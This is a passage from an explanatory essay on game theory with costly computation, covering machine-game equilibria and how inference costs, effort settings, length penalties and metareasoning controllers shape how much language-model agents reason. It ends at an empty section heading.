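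Costly computation can also make true randomness unnecessary. Professional tennis players switch between serving left and serving right too often for their choices to be random. Halpern and Pass suggest that this may not hurt them if finding the pattern would take the receiver too much concentration. In their model, the server stretches a few random bits into a long sequence with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random to anyone without a great deal of computing power. A receiver with a limited program can guess each serve correctly with probability at most ½ + ε. If a right guess earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, he gains at most 2ε per serve. For 1,000 serves and an ε of 0.0001, that is 0.2 in total, so he won't try if the effort of guessing would lower his payoff by more than 0.2. Neither player then has a reason to change strategy, even though the server is predictable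 in principle.

### When an equilibrium must exist

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free, under the following conditions:

- Each player has finitely many possible types.
- The players start from a finite set of programs that don't randomise.
- They may also use any program that first picks one of these at random, without looking at the type, and then runs it. The picking must end with probability 1, but it may take any length of time.
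- Such a program costs only as much as the one it picks.
- A computer can calculate the game's probabilities and utilities to any desired accuracy.

Players may still pay for everything else, such as running time or memory. Under these conditions, a rock-paper-scissors player can repeat the two-toss method until it gives a move, and he pays only for that fixed move. This restores the usual equilibrium.

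A related theorem covers games in which all computation is free. It requires finitely many types, a limit on the length of the programs' outputs, and the same condition on probabilities and utilities. Some games have equilibria only with irrational probabilities, so the proof must show that a program can produce them.

The assumption that randomising is free is easier to defend if nobody actually randomises. Suppose a third of a player's possible opponents always play rock, a third always play paper and a third always play scissors. Each opponent uses a fixed program that needs little computation, but a player who doesn't know which kind he will meet faces the same odds as against a perfect randomiser. Halpern and Pass take this interpretation from the game theorist Robert Aumann, and Hernández and Solan give a similar defence of their random automata. It suits strangers who meet once, but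 is less convincing for two people who play each other every week, since each would soon notice that the other always makes the same move.

Halpern and Pass view the loss of equilibria as "a feature", because taking computation into account should make theorists rethink basic notions. This is reasonable if the lack of an equilibrium reflects something about the players. Two people who find it a strain to randomise, for example, may well keep adjusting to each other without settling. But a theory without an equilibrium doesn't predict how they will adjust, which would require a model of how they learn.

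### Telling a mediator everything

The revelation principle, which people who design auctions and voting rules rely on, also fails when players pay to compute. According to the principle, if players reach an equilibrium by communicating through a trusted mediator, that mediator can be replaced with one for which it is an equilibrium for every player to report his whole type truthfully and then follow the mediator's advice. Where the principle holds, a designer can consider only systems that ask players for their whole type and give them no reason to lie.

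Halpern and Pass give a counterexample. Two players each receive an n-digit binary number. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. A player gets 1 if he correctly says whether the numbers are identical and has sent fewer than k + 2 digits, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose n is 1,000 and k is 9. Each player sends his first ten digits, and the mediator tells them whether the digits match. Two different numbers agree in at most nine places, so they differ somewhere in the first ten. Both players always get 1, and neither can do better. But a player who reported all 1,000 digits would get 0 whatever the mediator did with them, so no mediator can make full reporting an equilibrium.

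The players in this example are honest, but they leave out most of what they know because reporting it would take too much effort. A designer who accounts for this effort can still ask for honest answers, but must also decide which questions are worth asking.

### Second thoughts during the game

When computation is costly, the program that is best before a player learns his type may not be best afterwards, as in the primality bet. There he had to know the answer to pick the right program, but the best program can also change in games where picking it requires no such knowledge.

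Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, give an example with one player, whose input is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A small program is free and earns 2 on input 0 and 4 on input 1. A larger one earns 3 and 4, but costs 0.75 whatever the input is. Their values are:

| | Before seeing the input | After seeing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Small program | ½(2) + ½(4) = 3 | 2 |
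| Large program | ½(3) + ½(4) − 0.75 = 2.75 | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 |

The player should choose the small program, but if he then sees a 0, he will wish he had the large one. He can't plan to switch only when he sees a 0, because a program that carries out that plan is as large as the large one, so it costs 0.75 on both inputs. If the charge were for running time instead of size, he would pay it only on input 0. The plan would then be worth ½(2.25) + ½(4) = 3.125, and he would have chosen it from the start.

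Game theorists rule out strategies that a player would want to abandon partway through a game by requiring a sequential equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is best at every point in the game given his beliefs there, even at points the players never expect to reach. In a standard game, the rules determine what a player knows at each point. In a machine game, his program's current state determines it, so he chooses what he will know when he chooses his program, and it can be rational to choose one that forgets things. His beliefs in a given state are the probabilities of the different ways he could have reached it. For a state he never expects to enter, Halpern and Pass derive these beliefs by assuming that programs make rare errors and letting the probability of error approach zero.

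They define two versions of sequential equilibrium. In an interim sequential equilibrium, no player in any state would gain by switching to another available program from then on. In an ex ante sequential equilibrium, this has to hold only for switches that leave the player's costs unchanged whenever the game doesn't pass through that state. The small program is an ex ante sequential equilibrium, because switching to the large one after a 0 would also raise the cost on input 1. It isn't an interim one, and the large program isn't even a Nash equilibrium, so this game has no interim sequential equilibrium.

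The two versions coincide when a change to one part of a program never affects the cost of runs that don't use that part. Charges for running time or tape use meet this condition. A charge for the number of states does too, if the player can rearrange the states he has but can't add any. Halpern and Pass compare this restriction to changing the software in the middle of a game when it is too late to buy new hardware.

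Every sequential equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomising has neither. If a Nash equilibrium exists and the set of programs is finite, there is also an ex ante sequential equilibrium with the same results. If keeping an unused state always reduces a player's payoff, every Nash equilibrium is an ex ante sequential equilibrium. Players then drop any state they never enter, which is also why tit for tat was ruled out in Rubinstein's game, so there are no unreached states in which a program could make a bad move.

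A player can also avoid reasons to change plans by not observing the other player's move. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which Alice moves first and Bob would want to answer c with c. In the standard theory, this rules out an equilibrium in which both play d, because Bob would change his mind if Alice played c. But Bob can choose a program that plays d without reading Alice's move. The program has no state in which Bob learns that Alice played c, so he never has a reason to change it. When computation is free, both playing d passes even the interim test.

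## How inference costs reach a language-model agent's choices

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many current models generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before they write an answer. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search files, run programs or send messages and see the results before its next step. The agent could reason for longer before each step, but every token costs money, so it seems to face the stopping problem with a real price instead of an assumed one.

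Charged computation describes the agent's behaviour only if four things are true:

1. Inference (running the trained model) has a cost that we can measure.
2. That cost was part of the objective that shaped the agent's behaviour.
3. The agent can estimate what more reasoning would gain.
4. The agent can act on the estimate.

Inference costs are easy to measure for a language model, whereas measuring mental effort was a large part of the difficulty with people, because nobody knows how much effort it takes a juror to listen.

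### What reasoning costs

In November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic charged $4 per million tokens that its model Claude Opus 5.5 read and $20 per million that it generated, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Reasoning has no separate price and is billed as output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that developers pay for reasoning tokens even though they can't see them. If a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and answers in 300, the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens.

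Suppose an agent running on Opus 5.5 could reason for another 20,000 tokens before it acts, and that this would raise its chance of success by two percentage points. The extra reasoning costs 20,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.40. If success is worth V dollars, the gain is worth 0.02V, so the reasoning pays only if V is more than $0.40 / 0.02 = $20. In general, it pays if

V > (price per token × extra tokens) / (gain in the probability of success).

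The threshold depends on the model and also on how soon the customer wants the answer:

| Model and rate | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 20,000 tokens | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (short prompts) | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, batch | $10 | $0.20 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, standard | $20 | $0.40 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | $40 | $0.80 | $40 |
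| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $40 | $0.80 | $40 |

The table assumes the same two-point gain throughout, which is unrealistic across models but reasonable for the three rates of Opus 5.5. A customer who can wait for a batch job pays half the standard price, and one who wants tokens up to 2.5 times as fast pays double. Delay often matters more than price. The fast rate would be worth paying for Horvitz's patient, who gasps for breath while the computer refines its estimate.

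An agent's bill also includes more than reasoning. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output costs $0.58, of which $0.30 is for output. An extra 20,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the total by about 70%. A web search costs one cent, the price of 500 output tokens from Opus 5.5, plus the tokens needed to read the results. An agent that considers only the price of reasoning could overlook that searching is a cheaper way to find the answer.

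### Who pays and who bears the errors

Halpern and Pass's agent bears both the burden of its own computation and the outcome of its choice. A language model bears neither, and the person who pays for its computation may not be the one affected by the outcome. A developer who buys tokens pays for each one. A subscriber to a chat application pays a flat fee for a usage allowance, so extra reasoning only uses up allowance he could have spent on something else. Anthropic tells its subscribers that low and medium effort "stretch your usage further". A subscriber who never reaches his limit has no financial reason to economise, and the provider pays for any extra computation he uses.

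The provider's incentives therefore depend on how it charges. It earns revenue even from reasoning that doesn't help if it sells by the token, and saves money even by cutting reasoning that does help if it charges a flat fee. Customers can leave if the answers are poor or the bills too high, but they can't easily tell whether 20,000 hidden tokens were worth buying.

The token price also leaves out the harm a mistake does to other people. Suppose success is worth $10 to the person paying, and a failure costs a third party $100. Two more percentage points of success are worth $0.20 to the payer, which is less than the $0.40 they cost, so he should stop the agent there. To the payer and the third party together, they are worth 0.02 × $110 = $2.20. An agent that responds perfectly to the token price would therefore still think too little. The theory allows us to add the third party's loss to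 the utility function, but it isn't included by default.

### Effort settings and token limits

A customer can most directly influence how much a model reasons through an effort setting. Anthropic's current models have five levels, from low to max, and OpenAI offers a similar range. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the level affects everything the model generates, including tool calls, but is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than at higher levels. At medium, it may skip reasoning on simple requests, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

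A separate setting puts a hard cap on reasoning and answer together, whereas the effort level works somewhat like a charge for computation. A cap can waste money, because a model that uses it up on reasoning may never get to the answer. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, tested small agents with a limit of 4,096 tokens on 165 questions that often require tools and several steps. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, reached the limit on 164 of the questions and left 130 answers incomplete.

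The user chooses an effort level rather than a price, and has to change it manually if the stakes change. Anthropic states that at the max level the model optimises for capability without regard to token cost, often for only a small gain over the next level down. At the low level, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check in long agent tasks, and that check might have caught a serious mistake.

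The person who picks the setting fits the theory of charged computation better than the model does. Like Halpern and Pass's agent, this person chooses among programs and pays for the one they run. Anthropic's four main models, with five levels each, give them twenty programs to choose from. They also have to find out what each program is worth. Anthropic advises customers to test the levels on their own tasks and to use the highest ones only where they have measured a gain.

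### A penalty for length

For the model itself to economise, the cost has to enter its training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer can subtract a penalty γ for each token:

score = success − γ × tokens,

where success is 1 or 0. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. That is a company's description of its own product, but it would be surprising if developers who sell tokens in such quantities ignored how many a task takes.

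Even so, a penalty on tokens is different from their price. If the penalty γ is 0.0001 per token, then 1,000 tokens count as much as a tenth of a success. At $20 per million tokens, those 1,000 tokens cost two cents, so training teaches the model to act as if a success were worth 20 cents, which is far too little for a customer who values it at $20. The same penalty also can't be right for all three rates at which Anthropic sells Opus 5.5, since it implies a different value of success at each.

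The penalty also rewards short output whether or not more reasoning would help. Suppose an agent gets routine and hard tasks equally often, and reasoning for 1,000 tokens raises its success rate from 90% to 91% on routine tasks and from 40% to 70% on hard ones.

| Policy | Success rate | Average tokens | Score if γ = 0.0001 | Score if γ = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 0.650 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
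| Reason on routine tasks only | 0.655 | 500 | 0.605 | 0.555 |
| Reason on hard tasks only | 0.800 | 500 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Always reason | 0.805 | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.605 |

With either penalty, the best policy is to reason only on the hard tasks. But a model that can't tell hard tasks from routine ones has to treat them alike, so it does best to reason on every task under the smaller penalty and on none under the larger one. Never reasoning lowers its success rate on hard tasks by 30 points. The penalty makes output shorter whether or not the model can tell where reasoning helps, so a halving of a model's tokens after training is weak evidence that the model allocates them well. Reasoning only on routine tasks would also halve them.

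### Rewarding reasoning for what it adds

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training reward on the value of computation (expected gain minus cost). Their reward for a chain of reasoning is

log P(right answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(right answer, given the question alone) − γ × tokens.

P is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. For each question, the model generates four chains of reasoning. The procedure scores them, discards those that score below the average for that question, and trains the original model to imitate the rest. After five rounds, De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with an established method, STaR, which trains on chains that lead to the right answer, whatever their length. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.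 A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) used an average of 171 tokens, compared with 223 under STaR, and its accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 47.4%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the average was 146 tokens, compared with 215, and accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9%. The margins of error overlap, so it is safe to conclude only that the models used 23–32% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

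This explicitly includes a cost in the objective, but the reward differs from the value of computation. Calculating the reward requires the right answer, which is available only in training. An agent that computes the value of a step uses its own uncertain beliefs to predict what the step will gain, whereas this model learns a habit of reasoning more on some questions than on others. As in the stopping problem, such a habit can go wrong when circumstances change.

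Because the formula uses logarithms, raising the probability of a right answer from 1% to 10% earns the same reward as raising it from 10% to 100%, although the second improvement produces ten times as many additional right answers. In the experiments γ was 0.1, so under the formula as written, either improvement would justify only 23 tokens.

The term for answering without reasoning is the same for all four chains, so it cancels when the procedure compares each chain with their average. The selection favours shorter and more helpful chains, but it doesn't test whether the model should have reasoned at all unless one of the four is nearly empty.

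### Continue, stop or switch

Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, hold that current models cannot predict the benefit of further computation, and they build a separate forecaster to do so. (Oh and Gobet similarly object that systems which generate and check answers leave out the monitoring that should decide when to start reasoning.) The forecaster is a small network attached to a reasoning model, which it leaves unchanged. To train it, Zabounidis and colleagues let the model reason about mathematics problems, interrupted it at regular intervals and recorded how often it could already answer correctly. The forecaster learned to use the reasoning so far to predict the probability of a correct answer after 512 more tokens, after 1,024, and so on up to 8,192.

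The objective is the expected reward of the best answer found, minus λ times the computation used. The user sets λ with each question and can change it without retraining the model. We can read λ as the price of a token divided by the value of success. If tokens are $20 per million and success is worth $20, λ is one millionth, so the penalty for 20,000 tokens is 0.02 of a success, as in the break-even case. Zabounidis and colleagues stress that no single λ is correct. An agent deciding whether a fruit is edible needs an answer before the fruit spoils, but a botanist cataloguing the species can wait.

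The rule for using the forecasts comes from a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A person faces several closed boxes, each with a cost of opening it and an uncertain prize, and may keep only one prize. Here a box is a line of reasoning. If t more tokens would give a right answer with probability p, its index is

g = 1 − λt/p.

The agent pursues the line with the highest index and stops when no index is above the value of its best answer so far. Suppose that value is 0.6, that 8,000 more tokens would produce a right answer with probability 0.8, and that λ is 0.00001. The tokens then cost 0.08, the index is 1 − 0.08/0.8 = 0.9, and the agent continues. If λ were 0.00005, the index would be 0.5 and the agent would stop. If the agent could also switch to a smaller model with a 50% chance of being right and a cost of 0.016, that model's index would be 0.968, so the agent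 should try it first even though it is less likely to succeed.

Because the forecasts extend over thousands of tokens, the rule can avoid the error of looking only one step ahead, which made the agent in the stopping problem quit after a single signal. But opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals its prize, whereas an agent that finishes a line of reasoning usually doesn't learn whether its answer is right. With the larger model and a λ of 0.00003, the tokens cost 0.24. The rule assigns the second attempt a value of 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, so the agent continues. That is correct if the agent can check its answers, as a programmer with a good set of tests can. If it can't tell which of two answers is right, the second attempt may be worth as little as 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, in which case the agent should have stopped.

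Zabounidis and colleagues tested the method on four sets of mathematics problems with three sizes of the Qwen3 model. For the middle size, using the forecast to decide when to stop took 26% less computation on average than fixed cut-offs with the same accuracy. When the method also chose among the three sizes, its peak accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of always using the largest. With a high λ, the models spent a smaller share of their tokens on the hardest problems, which is optimal under the theory when the model probably can't solve a problem. The forecaster was sometimes overconfident and kept the model working on problems it was unlikely to solve.

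### Short and long runs from the same state

An agent with many steps left has another reason to save tokens, because it may need them later. In one setting in *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for a task of up to twenty steps and can choose a limit of 128 or 1,024 tokens for each step. Over twenty steps, this budget can cover the higher limit on at most six if the rest get the lower one.

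The benefit of a long allowance may also appear only later. An agent that thinks too briefly about two conflicting calendar entries may overwrite the wrong one and then need several steps to repair it. Yan and colleagues therefore measure the benefit over the whole task:

1. They pause the agent at some step and save its history, memory, remaining budget and surroundings.
2. From this state they run the task to the end twice, once with the short allowance for the current step and once with the long one. Both runs follow the same policy afterwards.
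3. They record the difference in final quality and the difference in total processing, which includes searches and repairs.
4. A small controller learns to predict both differences from what the agent can see at that step.

In use, the controller relies on predictions instead of running both versions. It adds the predicted gain in quality to a small multiple of the predicted saving in processing, subtracts a penalty for using up the budget, and grants the long allowance if the result isn't negative. The penalty depends on how much of the remaining budget the extra tokens would take and on whether enough would be left for short reasoning at every later step. It is zero at the last step, when unused tokens have no further use. The agent's overall cap therefore affects each step through a penalty that reflects what the tokens could have achieved later, and the controller learns how heavily to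 weigh it.

PORA's success rates were far above those of earlier methods on memory tasks, by 17 to 33 percentage points, but most of that lead comes from the rest of the agent. The same agent with a fixed allowance also beat those methods easily. It is the better comparison for judging the controller:

| Tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value store (155) | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
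| Memory, vector store (155) | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary (155) | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming (126) | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service (40) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics (500) | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

In programming and customer service, PORA led the agent that always reasoned at length by a single task, and with running summaries it did worse. It more clearly reduced computation, using about half as many tokens as that agent in programming and making 31% fewer requests to the model in mathematics.

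The comparisons seem to matter. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the measured differences among the saved states before training, the programming agent solved 83 problems instead of 93. But they ran each version only once per state and fitted the memory controllers on no more than two dozen pairs, so the estimates are rough. Success on the vector-store tasks also depended on the weight on the budget charge, falling from 81.3% to 72.9% when they halved the weight and to 76.1% when they doubled it.

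PORA and Re-FORC both use a controller outside the language model to estimate what reasoning will gain and to act on that estimate. The model and its controller together are therefore the best candidate for an agent that satisfies the four conditions.

### When the estimate costs more than it saves

Controllers bring back the regress, because estimating the value of reasoning takes computation too. A customer who tests effort levels by hand can see how large that cost is. Suppose success rates are 80% at one level and 82% at the next, which uses 20,000 more tokens per task. For the difference to be twice its standard error, he needs about 3,100 tasks at each level, if the results are independent. The extra reasoning alone then costs over $1,200. If success is worth $10 to him, finding out that he should stay at the lower level saves him $0.20 per task, so he recovers the cost of the test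 after about 6,200 tasks. That may suit a company that handles a million requests, but not somebody with fifty. (Running both levels on the same tasks would usually reduce the number needed.)

The same applies to automatic controllers. The designer trains PORA once and spreads that computation over all later tasks, as Russell and Subramanian's designer did with the mail sorter. Other computation recurs on every task. One version of Re-FORC keeps several partial lines of reasoning open and moves among them. With budgets below about 25,000 tokens, it does worse than a simpler version that finishes each line before deciding whether to start another, because it uses too many tokens on lines it never completes.

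Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations*, measured a controller's own computing time. After two rounds of searching for evidence, an agent had to answer a question or search further. A simple controller decided directly from the text so far. A more elaborate one first predicted whether simulating the possible continuations would be quick, and did so only if it would. The table gives averages over 71 questions, with answers scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct one:

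| Method | Answer score | Output tokens | Controller's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.434 | 561 | none |
| Always search | 0.534 | 1,410 | none |
| Simple controller | 0.519 | 1,369 | 272 ms |
| Elaborate controller | 0.519 | 1,372 | 279 ms |

The elaborate controller took seven milliseconds longer than the simple one, a negligible delay, but its answers were not detectably better. Compared with always searching, both controllers saved only about 40 output tokens per question, worth less than a tenth of a cent at $20 per million, and gave slightly worse answers. Unless they also saved a good deal on input tokens, a customer would have done better to let the agent search every time.

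Karpov and colleagues also prove that some quantities a controller might need are hard to compute exactly in general. Suppose an agent has many tasks and could make one more attempt at each, with a known cost and a known gain. Counting the sets of attempts that fit a budget and achieve a required total gain is #P-complete, so no known exact method stays fast as the number of tasks grows.

An agent can often tell which of two options is better without knowing how good either is. Suppose searching and answering could both lead to the same later situation. To the extent that this situation is equally likely under each option, what follows it adds the same value to both, so the controller doesn't need to calculate that part. Karpov and colleagues tested this shortcut on 404 decisions in small artificial models. It always picked the same action as the full calculation and took 2.9 milliseconds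 on average instead of 12.9. In the smallest models, though, finding the shared part took longer than using a cruder method that didn't look for it.

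## Whether language models think longer where it pays

Language models write more before some answers than before others, even without the controllers and special training described in the last section. To tell whether they write more where it helps, we need to know what an agent that is penalized for each token it writes would do.

Suppose the agent sets an allowance of t thousand tokens for a problem and uses all of it. As long as it hasn't found the solution, each further token is equally likely to produce it, and finding it takes τ thousand tokens on average. The chance of success is then 1 − e^(−t/τ). If a success is worth 1 and a thousand tokens cost c, the best allowance is

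t = τ × ln(1/(cτ)),

or nothing at all if cτ is 1 or more. For two prices, this gives:

| Average tokens needed for a solution | Best allowance if c = 0.02 | Best allowance if c = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,900 | 3,200 |
| 5,000 | 11,500 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 16,100 | 9,200 |
| 20,000 | 18,300 | 4,500 |
| 40,000 | 8,900 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

An agent should reason longer on harder problems up to a point, then less as they get harder still, and it should drop a hopeless problem at once. If the price per token doubles, the agent should reason less on every problem, by 18% on the easiest in the table and by 76% on those that take 20,000 tokens. A model that writes more on harder problems may be following the expected gain, or it may write more whenever a problem looks hard. We can distinguish the two by looking at what the model does on problems it can't solve and when tokens become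 scarce.

### The dispute over human thinking time

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people take on the same problems. The model wrote more on problems that took people longer. The published version covers seven kinds of reasoning task. Within a task, the correlation between the model's token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57, so either accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The correlation between task averages was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven points.

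Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the reasoning tokens didn't seem to improve accuracy much. They varied the length of reasoning in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, and also tested it with no reasoning at all. On five of six tasks, accuracy hardly changed. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the training data paired harder problems with longer solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern.

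If a model is just as accurate without its reasoning, an agent trying to limit its token use should answer immediately. The model's reasoning on those five tasks was therefore mostly unnecessary, however closely its length matched human thinking time. The suggested cause is less certain. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe an earlier experiment in which some models learned by imitating the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for the imitators, so copying long solutions seems to reproduce only part of the pattern.

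Hu and Wang also summarise two other letters and the replies to all three. Yueqing Hu argued that reasoning tokens may help a model produce its later text without recording the computation behind its answer. Dujmović compared birds with cars to argue that two systems can behave alike while working differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing how demanding the problems are, not claiming that models and people solve them by the same steps. They added that reasoning needn't be an accurate record to reflect how much effort thinking takes, since people's reports of their own thoughts aren't fully accurate either. They told Vankov and colleagues that reasoning length is linked to accuracy and reflects several sources of difficulty in arithmetic.

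The replies give good reasons to take the correlation seriously, but it can show only that models adapt to difficulty. The correlation would be the same if a model wrote ten times as much as it needed on every problem.

The correlation may also depend on the task. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used invented Italian-sounding words in two experiments of 50 items each. In one, 60 people chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. In the other, 60 more chose which of two real words was closer to an invented one. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini did the same tasks with two prompts. Only one of the eight correlations between reasoning tokens and human response times was statistically significant (0.28, for o4-mini), and there is about a one in three chance of getting at least one such result by luck in eight tests. Under the theory, this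 doesn't count against the models, because people disagreed about most of the items, so it isn't clear that longer thought would lead to a better answer.

### Turning the effort setting

Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort on six of the tasks from the dispute. The setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they wrote almost as much at low effort as at high effort. The correlation across tasks between how much they wrote and human response times also stayed nearly the same (0.893, 0.887 and 0.892). Hu and Wang conclude that the models learn during training how much to write on each kind of problem, and that the setting only sets an upper limit.

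If the lengths barely change, the correlation can't change much either, and Hu and Wang acknowledge that a failed manipulation would make the result uninformative. Their statistical test of whether the setting affects the match with people was also inconclusive. The evidence for a ceiling is no stronger, because a ceiling too high to cut anything off would produce the same results as a setting that does nothing.

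The evidence that the models adapt to difficulty is better. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the harder version of an arithmetic problem, such as one with more digits or more numbers to add. The count includes differences of any size, even three extra tokens, so the apparent conflict with what Vankov and colleagues found for one- and two-digit sums may not be real. The lengths also hardly varied with the effort setting, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times.

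Some commercial models respond much more strongly to the effort setting. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports experiments on how the presentation of options, such as making one the default, affects an agent's choices. With a default present, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. The experiments also suggest that the amount of reasoning isn't closely tied to the stakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when one option was the default as when none was.

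GPT-5's behaviour shows that a model can follow an instruction to think less. To show that a model adapts to cost, an experimenter would also have to find that it cuts reasoning most where reasoning helps least. The agent in the table at the start of this section makes very unequal cuts when the price doubles.

### Changing method as the problem grows

An agent can also save computation by picking a different method. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave models a puzzle with 3 to 16 on/off variables. Two of the variables determine an outcome by a known logical rule, and the model has to find the pair from a list of trials. It can check each pair in turn against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross off whatever each one rules out. Checking pairs requires remembering only one pair at a time, while crossing off requires a record of everything still possible.

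The models were DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, with a non-reasoning model from each family for comparison. Another language model classified the methods they used, agreeing with human labels 86% of the time on a test set of 100. With very few variables, the models mostly checked pairs. As the number of variables grew, they increasingly crossed off instead, which makes sense because the number of pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

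The models switched less when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on", and the Qwen models hardly switched at all. Hu and colleagues attribute this to each trial ruling out fewer pairs under this rule, but that isn't generally true. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial. Under "exactly one", the trial leaves either 64 or 56 of the 120 pairs. Under "both are on", a positive outcome leaves 28 pairs and a negative outcome leaves 92. The negative outcome is more than three times as likely, so "both are on" leaves more pairs on average.

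Memory explains the difference better. After a positive outcome under "both are on", the model can rule out every variable that was off and keep track of only the other eight. Under "exactly one", one trial never rules out a variable, so the model has to keep track of dozens of pairs. It is therefore reasonable to keep checking pairs one at a time.

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving computation. Their results show models adapting their method to the structure of a problem, but the researchers didn't vary the penalty for using tokens or compare how much computation each method would have needed on the same puzzle. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing, in which people list the cases when there are few and look for shortcuts when there are many. Puzzle size, the number of trials and their interaction explained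 only a modest part of the choice of method (a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

### Long failures

A model can detect that a problem is hard and still work on it for too long. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separates the two by comparing the lengths of successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data for six open-weight reasoning models. The main task, H-ARC, has 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and fills in a grid. Five of the models had enough data on this task to compare successes with failures. All five tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

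When attempts at the same puzzle were compared, people's successes lasted about 27% longer than their failures, while the models' successes were about 21% shorter than theirs. The differences were in the same directions on a test of intuitive reasoning, though the human difference was small enough to be chance. On a test of relational reasoning, successes were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, though each model made only five to eight mistakes.

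Many of the models' failures were on problems they were unlikely to solve. One model, QwQ-32B, failed 380 of the 400 puzzles. After adjusting for length, the models' failed attempts at H-ARC also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than their successful ones. On the relational test, the failed attempts were more repetitive.

A good policy can produce failures that take longer than successes, so the data don't establish that people drop hopeless problems and models don't. A programmer who can test her solutions stops as soon as one works, so her failures are the attempts in which she used up her whole allowance. The reader in the stopping problem, who quits at a lead of two signals, takes equally long on average whether he ends up right or wrong. Short failures show only that someone gave up early, which was a mistake if another ten minutes would probably have solved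 the puzzle. The data also contain only one attempt per model per puzzle, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle and couldn't compare a single model's successes and failures on it.

Wang therefore proposes an experiment. A researcher would assign the same model and problem to different token budgets at random, collect repeated answers at each budget, and ask for a final answer in the same way whenever the reasoning ends or the budget runs out. The quantity to estimate is

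P(correct | do(B = b), model, item),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the budget B, instead of merely observing how much the model happened to write. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, the long failures may be the price of a policy that succeeds more often overall. If accuracy levels off while the model keeps writing, the extra tokens are wasted at any price above zero.

More reasoning can lower accuracy. *Critical Thinking* (2025) identifies a length of reasoning at which a model is most likely to be right. This length tended to be greater for tasks that would take a finite automaton more steps, but not for tasks that would require an automaton with more states.

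There is less evidence on commercial models. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* used multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on questions it got wrong and 2.0 on those it got right, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, took the same time on both. This pattern would appear if o3 simply took longer on harder questions and got more of them wrong. In *How AI agents search*, correct answers mostly followed shorter and less repetitive searches, but the differences were small and absent in some agents.

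### Six problems on one budget

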